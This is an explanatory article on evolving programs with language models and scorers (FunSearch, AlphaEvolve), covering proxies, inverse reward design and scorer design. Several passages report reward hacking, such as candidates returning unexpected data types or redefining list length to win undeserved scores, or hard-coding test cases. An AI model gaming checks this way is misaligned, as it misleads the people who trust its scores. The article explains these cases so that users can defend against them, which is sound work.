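# Evolving programs with language models when the scorer defines the goal

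## How a language model and a scorer evolve a program

Language-model-guided program search improves code automatically. A large language model, the *proposer*, writes new versions of the code, called *candidates*. Another program, the *scorer*, runs and grades each candidate, and the best-graded ones go back to the proposer as material for its next attempts. Papers also call the scorer an evaluator, fitness function or verifier. The method suits problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to grade, such as fitting circles into a square or assigning jobs to machines in a data centre.

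People were evolving programs long before language models existed. Genetic programming keeps a pool of programs and alters them with mutation, which changes a piece of one program at random, and crossover, which splices two together. People had to write those operators by hand, and Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, point out that good ones are hard to design. In 2022 Lehman and colleagues had a language model make the edits instead, to evolve control programs for simulated robots. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, announced in December 2023 (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023, *FunSearch*), applied the same approach to open problems in mathematics. Davis (2024) judged the excitement about FunSearch unwarranted, but his title, *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, fairly describes how it works. In May 2025 Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) extended the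 method from single functions to entire codebases. Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers on July 9, 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*).

### One turn of the loop

A run begins with a *seed program*, which already works but can be improved. A controller, which is ordinary code, prompts the proposer with the seed to get a better version. The controller runs the new program on test inputs, and the scorer gives the result a numerical score. The program and its score go into a *program database*. The controller then picks parents from the database for the next prompt, favouring those with high scores, and the cycle repeats. Novikov and colleagues give this loop in six lines of pseudocode. A run of AlphaEvolve may need thousands of proposals, and FunSearch needed around a million.

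The proposer supplies edits that make sense as code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes them as changes that respect the syntax and build on the logic of the parent programs, "not random character flips". The edits do not have to be right, however. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues) presents the scorer as FunSearch's guard against the plausible but false statements that language models produce. FunSearch discards any candidate that exceeds its time or memory limit or returns invalid output, so a bad idea uses only one model call and a little computing time, which is a large part of the method's appeal. But nothing else in the method checks the scorer, so an error in it goes uncaught at least until a person looks at the result.

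### Three rounds of a small example

One of FunSearch's test problems was online bin packing. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, each must go into a bin immediately, and the aim is to use as few bins as possible. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote fixed code that receives the items and puts them into bins. The language model could change only one short function, which gives a priority to each bin with enough room for the item. The fixed code then puts the item into the bin with the highest priority. The score was the negative of the number of bins used, so using fewer bins gave a higher score, and an invalid packing got no score.

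A small made-up example shows how the loop works. Each bin holds 10 units, and twelve items arrive with sizes 5, 3, 5, 7, 3, 5, 7, 3, 7, 5, 5, 5. The sizes add up to 60, so no rule can use fewer than six bins. All four rules below open a new bin when an item doesn't fit in any bin already in use.

| Round | Rule for placing an item | Bins used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Choose the started bin with the most free space | 8 | −8 |
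| 1 | Choose the started bin with the least free space that still fits the item | 7 | −7 |
| 2 | As in round 1, but open a new bin for every item of size 5 or more | 9 | −9 |
| 3 | As in round 1, but open a new bin rather than leave a gap of 1 or 2 | 6 | −6 |

In round 1 the prompt contains the seed and its score of −8. The proposer changes the rule to prefer the fullest bin instead of the emptiest, which uses one fewer bin. The new rule joins the seed in the database. FunSearch's actual seed was the round 1 rule, but the miniature starts from a worse one to leave room for three rounds.

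Round 2 fails because the candidate keeps the large items apart, putting each of the nine items of size 5 or 7 in its own bin. The packing is still valid, so the candidate stays in the database with a score of −9, but it is unlikely to become a parent.

For round 3, the controller goes back to the −7 rule, and the proposer adds an exception for small gaps. Under the round 1 rule, the first 3 goes into the bin with the first 5, leaving 2 units that no later item can fill. Under the new rule, the 3 goes into its own bin, which the first 7 later fills exactly, and the first 5 shares a bin with the second 5. The result is six full bins.

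One proposal happened to contain the idea that small gaps are wasteful, and the score rose to −6. Nobody had to build that idea into the system. The edit would have scored the same if the proposer had given a bad reason for it, or no reason.

### Who writes what

People do most of their work before the loop starts. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 11 mathematicians using AlphaEvolve, lists the user's inputs as a problem statement, an initial program and an evaluation function.

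The problem statement is ordinary prose included in the prompt. It can change what the proposer tries, but a requirement in it affects a candidate's grade only if the user also writes that requirement into the scorer.

The seed program has to run, but it can be simple. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* requests functionally correct code that needs optimising, and rules out incomplete code or a plain-language description on its own. According to Novikov and colleagues, single-line functions that return a constant of the right type can be enough to start from.

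Two comment markers in the seed separate editable code from locked code. The proposer may rewrite anything between the markers but nothing outside them. In the bin-packing case, the priority function is editable, while the code that moves items into bins is locked. The placement of the markers therefore determines which programs the search can find. For example, Google Cloud's *Define the search space and decision variables* explains that a user who will accept any machine-learning package puts the import lines inside the editable block, while one who needs a particular package declares it outside. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the default prompt contains only the editable block, and a separate setting adds the surrounding code.

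Google's cloud service provides the language models, the program database and the component that assembles prompts. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the customer is responsible for the scorer because the right metrics depend on each customer's business. The scorer is a script that runs on the customer's side. It fetches candidate programs from Google, compiles and tests them, and sends back one or more numbers for the service to maximise.

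The interface that Bäuerle and colleagues built includes a language-model assistant that drafts the problem statement, the seed and the scorer from a user's description of the problem. In their internal tests, the users' descriptions and the assistant's drafts were not always fully correct at first, so the interface has users run the set-up and inspect the output before they start a search that may take days. Even when the assistant writes the scorer, a person still has to decide whether it measures the right thing.

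In a correctly built system, the search cannot modify the scorer. Bäuerle and colleagues state this as a property of AlphaEvolve, and a beginners' tutorial from Google Cloud shows it in a circle-packing problem. Gemini, Google's language model, may propose any method of placing 26 circles in a square, but the scoring function and the checks for overlapping circles lie outside the markers that enclose the code it can change. A candidate whose circles overlap scores minus infinity, and Gemini receives a note about what went wrong.

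The markers prevent a candidate from changing the scorer, but a candidate can still get a high score in a way the scorer's author never intended. The same tutorial therefore overstates their effect when it says that they let the search optimise "without gaming the metric". Bäuerle and colleagues saw this problem with AlphaEvolve, where some candidates got undeserved high scores by returning an unexpected type of data to the evaluation function.

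### Goals, proxies and loopholes

The *intended goal* is what the people running the search want, whether or not the scorer measures it. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity they use in its place. Suppose the twelve items in the miniature stand for the deliveries to a warehouse. The intended goal is to use few bins on future deliveries, and the proxy is the number of bins used on this one list.

The rule that scores best on the list is not always the best rule for the warehouse. No item on the list is smaller than 3, so a gap of 1 or 2 is useless there, and the round 3 rule relies on that. If the warehouse receives items of sizes 5, 3, 2, 5, 3, 2, the round 1 rule packs them into two full bins, while the round 3 rule, which won the search, needs three. The winning rule's score was accurate and no one cheated, but the list lacked small items, and the search had no other information about what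 the warehouse receives.

Some proxies are much closer to the goal than this. If a mathematician wants the largest possible graph (a network of points and links) with a certain property, the scorer can check the property and return the graph's size, so the score hardly differs from the goal. The gap is usually larger in engineering. When Google used AlphaEvolve to improve job scheduling in its data centres, Novikov and colleagues graded candidates in a simulator fed with historical records of workloads and capacity. The simulator was a good proxy for the live machines, since measurements after the roll-out agreed with it. On a website or an app, where the score might be the number of clicks, the gap between the score and what people want from the service can be even larger.

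A *loophole* is a way to raise the score without serving the intended goal, and *reward hacking* is the use of one. Suppose the markers in the miniature had enclosed the whole packing routine and the scorer only counted bins. A candidate that left every item unpacked would use no bins and score 0, beating the best score for a valid packing, −6. FunSearch's scorer closes this loophole by checking that the packing is valid before it counts the bins.

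Loopholes also turn up where the goal looks precise. Georgiev and colleagues, who tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, report a "cheating phenomenon" and trace some of it to scorers that tested a global condition only approximately. For example, a problem may require a function to be positive everywhere. If the scorer checks only a finite number of points, a candidate that dips below zero between them can still pass.

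Such cases are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people turn it into a target. Before a program search starts, the number of bins a rule uses on a list is a good indicator of the rule's quality, because nobody designed the rule around that list. The search then generates thousands of rules and keeps those with the best scores. Some of these rules pack well in general, while others happen to suit the list or exploit a gap in the scorer's checks, and both kinds can have equally good scores.

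InfoQ (2026), covering AlphaEvolve's general release, warned that the search "will exploit anything the evaluator fails to measure", for example by producing fast code that is subtly wrong in ways the tests miss. This is probably too strong as a prediction about every run. Georgiev and colleagues also obtained constructions that held up under proof, and in one case a computer checked the proof line by line. A gap in the scorer does damage only if a proposal scores higher because of it, and a capable model given the problem statement may propose mostly sensible ideas.

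The loop does not reward a program simply for being sensible. FunSearch slightly favors shorter programs when it picks parents, and AlphaEvolve users can add a language model's opinion of a candidate to the scores, which makes that opinion part of the scorer. Neither feature makes the intended goal itself a basis for selection. An honest improvement therefore has no advantage over a lucky trick with the same score when the loop picks parents for the next candidates, and the trick may well be easier to find.

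## Stating the goal in the scorer, the prompt and the seed program

When selection acts only on scores, the scorer alone determines how the controller compares candidates. It doesn't fully specify the search, though, because the search can only keep what the proposer writes, and the user can influence that in several ways.

### Why an unscored wish has no force in selection

Suppose the problem statement in the bin-packing miniature includes a request for readable code, and two candidates both use six bins. One is short and clear, and the other is full of special cases. Both score −6, so the request doesn't affect which one the controller picks as a parent.

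The wish is even less likely to be met if it makes a high score harder to reach. Suppose a run produces 1,000 candidates, and the proposer follows the instruction well enough to make 800 of them readable. If one in 1,000 readable candidates reaches the top score, and one in 50 unreadable ones does, the run will produce on average 0.8 readable top scorers and 4 unreadable ones. The winner will probably be unreadable, even though most candidates are readable. Later rounds are likely to widen the gap, because their prompts include the unreadable winners as examples to build on.

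The controller ranks candidate programs by the scorer's formula, so the wording of a prompt can't change which of two given candidates ranks higher. The formula may not match the prose that describes it. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), which describes program search on problems in computer systems, includes a task of reordering a table before a language model processes it, so that the model can reuse more of its earlier computation. The reordering also had to be fast. The paper describes the score as an equally weighted average of the reuse rate and the runtime, but the formula beside it is 0.95 × reuse rate + 0.05 × 1/(1 + runtime). (Perhaps the phrase only means that the five test datasets count equally.) If one candidate had a reuse rate of 0.70 and a runtime of 4 seconds, and another had 0.66 and 1 second, the first would score higher under this formula, by 0.675 to 0.652. With equal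 weights on the same two terms, the second would score higher, by 0.58 to 0.45.

### What the proposer tries

Georgiev and colleagues describe an experiment in which the prompt changed the result anyway. The problem concerned Nikodym sets in a finite plane with q² points and q points on each line. A set of points is a Nikodym set if every point in the plane lies on some line whose other points all belong to the set. The whole plane qualifies, so the challenge is to leave out as many points as possible. When q is a perfect square, mathematicians already knew of Nikodym sets of size q² − q^(3/2) + O(q log q), where O(q log q) is a term that grows no faster than a constant times q log q.

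Without any hint, AlphaEvolve found only sets of size q² − O(q log q). Georgiev and colleagues then repeated the experiment and told AlphaEvolve that a set of size q² − q^(3/2) + O(q log q) was possible, without explaining how to build one. It immediately found sets of size q² − c·q^(3/2), for a small constant c, and eventually found several different constructions of the size in the hint. At q = 10,201, q^(3/2) is about 1.03 million and q log q is about 94,000. If the hidden constants are near 1, sets of the size in the hint leave out roughly ten times as many points as those found without it.

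The hint did not change how any candidate was scored, so a set of the better size would also have won the first run if the proposer had written one. This was one experiment run twice, so luck may explain part of the difference, though luck alone seems unlikely to explain a change in the rate of growth. It is less clear how the hint worked. The better construction was already in the literature, so the hint may have led the model to recall something from its training, or only steered it away from approaches that could never reach the target.

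In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran a more controlled comparison on packing 26 circles into a square. They used ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, and kept the seed program and all settings fixed. One prompt contained expert advice, such as the best known result and a suggestion to place circles at the corners and edges. The other contained very little domain knowledge. ShinkaEvolve reached the best bound from earlier work in all three runs with the expert prompt and in one of three with the plain prompt. This is weak evidence, because if the prompts made no difference, four successes in six runs would be split this way one time in five. But the difference is in the same direction as in the Nikodym result.

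It also fits the broader experience of Georgiev and colleagues, who found that AlphaEvolve "always performed much better" for subject experts than for other users. They credit the advice that experts put in the prompt. But this was not a trial, and experts may also write better scorers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt. Advice can probably also do harm if its gist is wrong, since AlphaEvolve, according to Georgiev and colleagues, keeps that gist while getting as much as it can out of the advice.

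A user can also influence proposals by withholding information. Georgiev and colleagues wanted programs that people could interpret and that worked for a wide range of sizes, so they showed AlphaEvolve its previous best solutions only for small sizes. They report that this seemed to encourage more fundamental ideas. The approach helped with interpretability without adding a term for it to the score.

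### What the starting code fixes

The seed program has a lasting effect on a run, even though the search is free to rewrite it. One task in *Let the Barbarians In* was to spread the parts of a large language model evenly across graphics chips, and to do so quickly. The seed, an open-source program from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, sorted the parts by load and then placed them one at a time in a loop that took 693 milliseconds. The winning program took 1.51 milliseconds. It replaced the loop with a zigzag pattern that placed all the parts at once, but it still sorted them first.

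In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) studied how early candidates affect search results on five tasks, including circle packing and finding a short route through 100 cities. They compared 72 variants of a simple search method and three published systems, and found that the median score of the first 15 candidates could predict the best score of the whole run. Some of this correlation is unsurprising, since a good search method should produce better candidates both early and late.

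Their second experiment is more convincing. They spent part of a fixed budget on many independent attempts to improve the seed, then started the ordinary search from the best one. The three published systems' final scores were 2% to 21% higher than in runs with the same total budget that started from the original seed. This is probably because candidates increasingly resemble each other as a search goes on, so a search that narrows around poor early candidates may never produce better ones. Rules that forced the search to keep more varied candidates did not reliably help.

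Sakarvadia and colleagues show that a run depends heavily on where it begins. This doesn't quite show that a seed program can convey what a person wants, because they chose their better starting points by score, so those starting points contained no information about the goal beyond what the scorer already measured. But if the starting point matters this much, a seed written with an unscored preference in mind, such as a simple structure, should make programs with that structure more common among the candidates. Selection can still remove those programs later if programs that violate the preference score higher.

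Locked code enforces requirements more firmly. FunSearch's fixed code considers only bins with room for the item, so no candidate can overfill one, and the score doesn't have to account for this requirement. It's fair to call the locked code part of the scorer, because it runs whenever the scorer grades a candidate. But the claim that the scorer is the full specification then becomes much less interesting, since "the scorer" now includes a good part of the program that the user wanted to improve.

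A run also draws on what the language model learned in training, which comes from neither the user nor the scorer. The model has learned from a great deal of human code, so when a prompt asks for a packing rule, it will usually write code intended to pack. Sakarvadia and colleagues tested how far this knowledge goes by having models improve the same seed many times, with no feedback from earlier attempts. This typically beat simple search methods that used feedback on circle packing, but typically lost to them on the 100-city route. So what a model learned in training can matter more than feedback, depending on the task.

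### The person who picks the winner

The person who chooses a candidate at the end of a run can apply standards that the scorer lacks. One mathematician in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues left a search running to see "whether simpler ones might emerge". Georgiev and colleagues valued one candidate for an idea, which its score did not measure. The candidate was AlphaEvolve's construction for Nikodym sets in three dimensions, which used complicated surfaces that were hard to analyse. They simplified it by hand, added ideas from probability, and arrived at a better construction.

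The user can only pick from the programs that a run produces, though, and nobody reads them all. A run of AlphaEvolve can produce tens of thousands, often thousands of lines long. The interface that Bäuerle and colleagues built lets users sort the programs by score and look at the top ones, so a program that the user would have loved, but that scored slightly lower, will probably go unread.

### One scorer or a series of them

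So far the scorer has stayed the same, but in practice people change it too. The study by Bäuerle and colleagues is the best record of how they do it. The team recruited 11 professors and senior researchers in mathematics from universities in the United States and Europe. Their programming experience ranged from almost none to proficient. Each participant had a 45-minute introduction to AlphaEvolve and then three months to use it on problems they chose. The team interviewed the participants after three or four weeks, read their messages in a shared discussion channel, and logged the set-up of all of their more than 2,300 experiments.

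Hardly any participants ran just one experiment per problem. Bäuerle and colleagues show how one participant, working on a problem about matrices, started and stopped short runs and changed the set-up several times before committing to runs of several days. Another gave AlphaEvolve's set-up assistant only a rough description, to "see what it guessed and then try and correct it". Participants also changed scorers after finding that an apparent success had exploited a loophole.

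Bäuerle and colleagues call this process *intentmaking*, which they define as discovering, framing and refining a problem specification by interacting with an AI system. They say users typically can't fully describe their objective before they start, and that results help them work it out.

In one exchange about such a revision, a participant wanted a small number of hyperplanes (flat cuts through a shape in many dimensions) that together slice every edge of the shape. The score rewarded only complete solutions with fewer cuts, so it didn't guide the search between one success and the next. The participant asked about partial scores, but pointed out that slicing 99% of the edges, which the obvious partial score would reward, is a very different problem from slicing all of them. The team then suggested a high penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions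 while complete ones still ranked first.

In this example the scorer changed but the mathematician's goal stayed the same. The study has good evidence that users revised their problem statements and scorers after seeing results, but weaker evidence that their goals changed, which is harder to establish from interviews and logs. The team that built the interface also ran the study, which had no comparison group and covered people who didn't have to worry about the cost of computing. With a tight budget, users might think longer and revise less.

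Revising the scorer can improve results more than searching harder. Gideoni and colleagues studied the uncertainty inequality, a problem from mathematical analysis where the aim is to lower the upper bound on a constant. Using the formulation from the earlier literature, AlphaEvolve and three other methods all lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the formulation and the scorer themselves, so that the search covered a larger class of functions and was easier to optimise. The three methods they reran all reached 0.3482, an improvement more than ten times as large as the first.

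Each run has one scorer, but a project usually goes through several. A user who replaces the third scorer with a fourth has judged the third to be wrong, and can't have used the third scorer to reach that judgement. The user's standard lies outside the whole series. People also stop revising when they run out of time, so even the last scorer may not meet that standard and can't be assumed to be the full specification of the goal.

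### Reading a written objective as evidence

If people keep correcting their scorers, it seems sensible to treat any one scorer as a clue to what its author wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes how a machine could do this in reinforcement learning, where a reward function rates outcomes much as a scorer grades programs. In the paper's running example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward with those terrains in mind and forgets about lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may later drive into lava, because the reward doesn't penalize it.

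Their proposal rests on one assumption, that a designer is likely to write a reward to the extent that it produces good behaviour in the world the designer had in mind. Let V(r, t) be the true value, under true reward t, of the behaviour that written reward r produces in that training world. The probability that the designer writes r is then

P(r | t) = exp(β·V(r, t)) / Σ exp(β·V(r′, t)),

where the sum (an integral when the options are continuous) runs over every reward r′ that the designer could have written. The number β expresses how good the designer is at the job. At β = 0 the designer picks at random, so the written reward reveals nothing, and as β grows it reveals more. Bayes' rule then turns this around and gives the probability of each possible true reward: P(t | r) ∝ P(r | t)·P(t).

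Alice's training world has no lava, so a true reward that punishes lava and one that ignores it give V the same values there. The written reward is therefore no evidence for either over the other, and the robot should remain unsure about lava. It then plans cautiously by drawing a sample of possible true rewards and choosing the route that does best when it judges each step by the least favourable reward in the sample. Some of those rewards punish lava heavily, so the robot goes around the lava.

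Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. They avoided it reliably in simple versions, but did worse when a classifier had already sorted the terrain into the categories that Alice knew. The drawback is that a cautious robot also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that it would be better to use the robot's uncertainty to ask the designer follow-up questions.

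This conflicts somewhat with intentmaking. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on the method, states that the designer implicitly knows the true reward. If Bäuerle and colleagues are right, some users don't yet have a settled goal for a machine to infer, and asking them about their goal might help them form it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, reach a similar view of written objectives from law and economics. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither party means it to require payment for rotten peas. Contracts have such gaps because people cannot foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify some of the things that matter. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards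 have gaps for parallel reasons, and they compare planned renegotiation to planned iteration on the reward. The mathematicians' short first runs fit this description rather well. In one respect, the mathematicians could change their terms more easily than the parties to a contract can, because a human contractor can demand payment before accepting new terms, while replacing a scorer takes some computing and the user's own time.

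Human contracts work despite their gaps because people fill them in. A worker paid only to move boxes will still walk around a vase in the way, because they would be blamed or charged for breaking it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call this unwritten requirement an implied term, and conjecture that AI systems will need some comparable way to draw on the norms of the people around them.

Selection in the standard loop uses one scorer and takes the highest score literally. It doesn't include any other scorers that the author might have meant. Suppose none of the twelve items in the miniature is fragile. A scorer that penalizes crushing fragile items and one that ignores fragility would then agree on the score of every packing rule, so the winner's −6 is no evidence of how it would pack a box of glasses.

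The proposer can fill in some implied terms, because a language model is trained on a lot of text about what people care about. It might add a check for fragile items without being asked. On a list with no fragile items, the check would not affect the score, so a later edit could delete it without penalty. If the list did contain fragile items and the scorer still ignored them, a rule that used a seventh bin to protect them would score worse than one that crushed them into six.

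That leaves the user to notice the missing term between runs and add it to the scorer. The follow-up questions that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had in mind could make this easier. A program search could run its ten best candidates on new inputs, including some fragile items, and show the user where candidates with the same score behave differently. The standard loop has no such step, though it would take little compute compared with thousands of calls to a language model.

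## Writing a scorer

A scorer is often a short program, but deciding what it should compute can take longer than any other part of a project. For *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), mathematicians used AlphaEvolve on a problem in algebraic geometry and spent the most time revising the scorer and the code around it until both matched the intended mathematics.

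Google Cloud publishes detailed advice on scorers for AlphaEvolve's customers. Because the advice comes from the product's vendor and consists mostly of rules without supporting experiments, it helps to compare it with what researchers report.

### What a candidate returns

The safest design is usually to have a candidate return as little as possible. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) gives a geometric example in which the candidate returns only the centres of some circles. The scorer rejects malformed output and computes the radius itself, so the candidate never reports its own result.

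A candidate can also return a search program instead of an answer. Georgiev and colleagues usually did this when they wanted one very good mathematical object. Each program ran for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and received the score of the best object it found. One slow call to a language model could then produce millions of fast trials, but such programs are hard to interpret. When they wanted a general construction, they had candidates take the size n as an input and scored them on many sizes.

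In either case the output should be plain numbers or text, because a more complicated object can mislead the checks. Bäuerle and colleagues were told of one candidate that defined a new kind of list and changed what its length meant.

### Gates and penalties

A *correctness gate* is a pass-or-fail check that a candidate must clear before its performance counts. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* advises customers to use one and to keep correctness out of the reward, so that a wrong answer gets a failure score however fast or efficient it is.

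Suppose a scorer adds the share of tests passed to the speed-up over the seed program. A candidate that passes four of five tests and runs three times as fast scores 3.8, while a fully correct candidate that runs twice as fast scores only 3.0, so the incorrect program ranks higher. A gate that rejects any candidate that fails a test would prevent this.

A gate gives the search no direction when almost every candidate fails. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025), which used AlphaEvolve to find structures for proofs about hard computing problems, therefore scored even invalid structures by how far they were from meeting the constraints. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* also recommends giving partial credit, so that a program that passes four of five tests gets 0.8 instead of no score. It recommends replacing even hard constraints with penalties that shrink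 as a candidate gets closer to meeting them.

The advice on Google Cloud's two pages is hard to combine, but a scorer can follow both pages by ranking every invalid candidate below every valid one, as in the hyperplane problem. In the speed-up example, a correct program could score its speed-up, which is always positive, and an incorrect one could score the share of tests it passes minus 1. The program that passes four of five tests would then get −0.2, which is above a program that passes none but below every correct program.

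Georgiev and colleagues used a penalty of this kind in a problem about sets of whole numbers up to N, where every pair in the set had to obey a rule. The score was the share of the numbers up to N that the set contained, minus the number of pairs that broke the rule. The share is at most 1 and each bad pair subtracts 1, so only a valid set can have a positive score. If each bad pair had subtracted only 0.001, a large set with hundreds of them could have scored highest. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* therefore advises customers to raise a penalty's weight if it has no effect on the search.

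A scorer can also combine a gate with a penalty. In one problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the goal is to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on an n × n grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. Georgiev and colleagues made the penalty infinite if any tiles overlapped. Otherwise, they added up how far the number of uncovered squares in each row and column was from one. Removing a one-square tile from a valid arrangement saves one tile but adds 2 to the penalty, so it makes the score worse.

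### Measuring performance

Google Cloud describes four ways to produce the number that the search maximises:

- A formula applied to the candidate's output is cheap and exact, but it captures only what its author put into it.
- Timing the code on real hardware measures speed directly, though the results vary from run to run.
- A simulation can stand in for something expensive or risky, if it is accurate enough.
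- If the candidate produces a predictive model, the scorer can test that model on data it was not trained on.

When the real test takes too many resources to run on every candidate, a search can also learn a less demanding substitute. In *Janus* (2026), a language model writes small programs that predict the test's result. The system fits their parameters to the real results it already has and uses the same results to choose which programs to keep.

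Google Cloud requires that a score rise whenever the solution gets better, which means it should be a good proxy for quality. It also requires that the same candidate always get the same score, which is easy to test by grading a candidate twice.

If a scorer uses random inputs, fixing the random seed makes comparisons fair but lets the search adapt to those particular inputs. Drawing new inputs each time avoids this, but then a candidate can win because its inputs happened to be easy. A scheduling task in *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) used one new random workload for each evaluation, so the researchers graded each run's best program again afterwards. Using several fixed workloads would be a reasonable compromise.

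### Why smooth scores help

A score guides the search better if it reflects small improvements. Georgiev and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of whether seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch one another, which other mathematicians had already proved possible. An obvious scorer, one that counts the cylinders that touch, would give zero to nearly every arrangement that a program tries, including some that are almost right, because two such cylinders touch only if their axes are exactly 2 apart.

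Georgiev and colleagues instead had AlphaEvolve minimise

L = Σ (2 − d_ij)²,

where d_ij is the distance between the axes of cylinders i and j. If an edit brings two axes from 2.3 to 2.1 apart, the count doesn't change, but that pair's contribution to L falls from 0.09 to 0.01. The program database can now tell which of the two arrangements is closer to a solution.

AlphaEvolve reduced L to around 10⁻²³ for seven cylinders in two hours. Georgiev and colleagues say a continuous score made the search faster and more successful here, though they offer this as a practical lesson rather than a measured comparison. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* likewise recommends dense scores, which reward partial success, over sparse ones.

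However, a smooth score makes near misses look good. For eight cylinders, where the question is still open, the lowest L that AlphaEvolve reached was 0.003. At that value, every pair of axes is within 0.06 of the right distance, so a scorer that accepted errors of 0.06 as rounding would have reported eight touching cylinders. Even for seven, numerical inaccuracies could give nearly parallel cylinders a falsely good score, so Georgiev and colleagues also checked that all the contacts lay inside a cube of side 100.

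### Test cases and time limits

A scorer can only reward performance on the cases it runs. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), an earlier paper on program search for computer systems, reports that narrow workloads led to candidates that hard-coded behaviour or fitted specific records of past activity. It recommends broader, more varied test sets that include edge cases.

A program can fail on cases the scorer leaves out. In the Olympiad tiling problem, Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve that the construction had to work for every n, but graded it only when n was a perfect square. The program it found produced optimal tilings for all perfect squares, but for only some other values of n. This gap was easy to see because the correct answer is known for every n. When a gap is harder to see, the user needs held-out tests.

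Adding cases makes every evaluation longer, and the scorer runs for every candidate. Google Cloud advises keeping each evaluation to about 10 minutes. A time limit also affects which programs win. In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, Sander (2026) gave each solver 120 seconds per problem, so a method that needed three minutes to overtake the others would have lost. If the user will later run the winner for hours, the limit may select the wrong method.

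An evaluation cascade saves time by running quick tests first. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) used one to evolve prompts for a language model that graded recorded runs of AI agents. The first stage tried each prompt twice on one recording. Prompts that scored above 0.01 went on to 15 recordings with five tries each, so a prompt that failed the first stage took 2 gradings instead of 75.

That threshold was low enough to remove only prompts that barely worked. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) evolved rules for what a language model should drop from its working memory. Only about 12% of candidates survived the cascade, which the paper estimates cut the computing needed by a factor of about eight. This reduction is useful only if the early tests agree with the full one, because a rule that does badly on a small sample will never reach the full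 test, even if it does well on everything else.

### Combining several measures

Most users care about more than one thing. Google Cloud's simplest suggestion is a weighted sum such as

score = w₁·accuracy − w₂·delay − w₃·memory,

after the user has rescaled the three measures to similar ranges. It prefers sums to ratios, which can become unstable when the denominator is small. A weighted sum gives the search one clear direction, but the user has to decide in advance how much accuracy a second of delay is worth.

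When a scorer adds up weighted scores, some good compromises can't win under any weights. Suppose candidate A scores 10 for speed and 0 for accuracy, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 4 on both. If the weights add up to 1, C always gets 4, while the better of A and B always gets at least 5. Yet a user may well prefer C, since A and B are both useless.

*Pareto selection* would keep C. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, and the search keeps all the candidates that no other dominates. *EvoRank* (2026), which evolves programs for ordering search results, does this with two measures of ranking quality and one of revenue, and uses a single combined number only to break ties. The user can then see the available trade-offs but still has to choose between them at the end, and the search has less direction.

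Google Cloud recommends no more than three to five metrics, because with too many, almost every program is best at something. If 1,000 candidates had unrelated random values on each metric, on average about 29 would be undominated (no other candidate beats them on every metric) with three metrics, 157 with five, and 765 with ten. With ten metrics, a search that kept every undominated candidate would therefore discard only about a quarter of the candidates. Real metrics are usually related, so the numbers will differ.

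Google Cloud also suggests turning one measure into a constraint, for example by maximising accuracy among programs that answer within a second. A limit is often easier to choose than a weight. Repeating the search with limits of half a second and two seconds shows how much accuracy the extra time adds.

### What to tell the proposer

The controller needs only a score, but the proposer can use more detailed feedback. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* describes feedback that includes the overall score, the separate measures and penalties, and text such as error logs. ShinkaEvolve (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) similarly stores measures and written feedback with each program and includes them in later prompts.

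Error messages can help a lot. In one task in *Let the Barbarians In*, a candidate hit the 600-second time limit. The system had the proposer repair it, and the new version took 2.6 seconds and became the best program of the run. A post on a Google developer forum, *Evolving LLM fine-tuning hyperparameters with AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, reports that the model learns its memory limit from out-of-memory messages and tends to stop proposing invalid settings after a few generations.

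Connecting results to particular edits also helps. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) describes a system that tells the proposer how changes to each component affected each measure. On ten of twelve datasets, the system matched the final score of AdaEvolve, an existing system, after a median of 31 of 100 iterations.

More detailed feedback isn't always better, though. *Let the Barbarians In* compared three levels of feedback and found cost reductions of 7.7% with minimal, 13.0% with moderate and 10.2% with detailed feedback. It attributes the smaller reduction with detailed feedback to overfitting. This is plausible, since a proposer that sees the result of every test case can write a special rule for each one, but a gap of about three percentage points could also be due to chance.

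### Language models as graders

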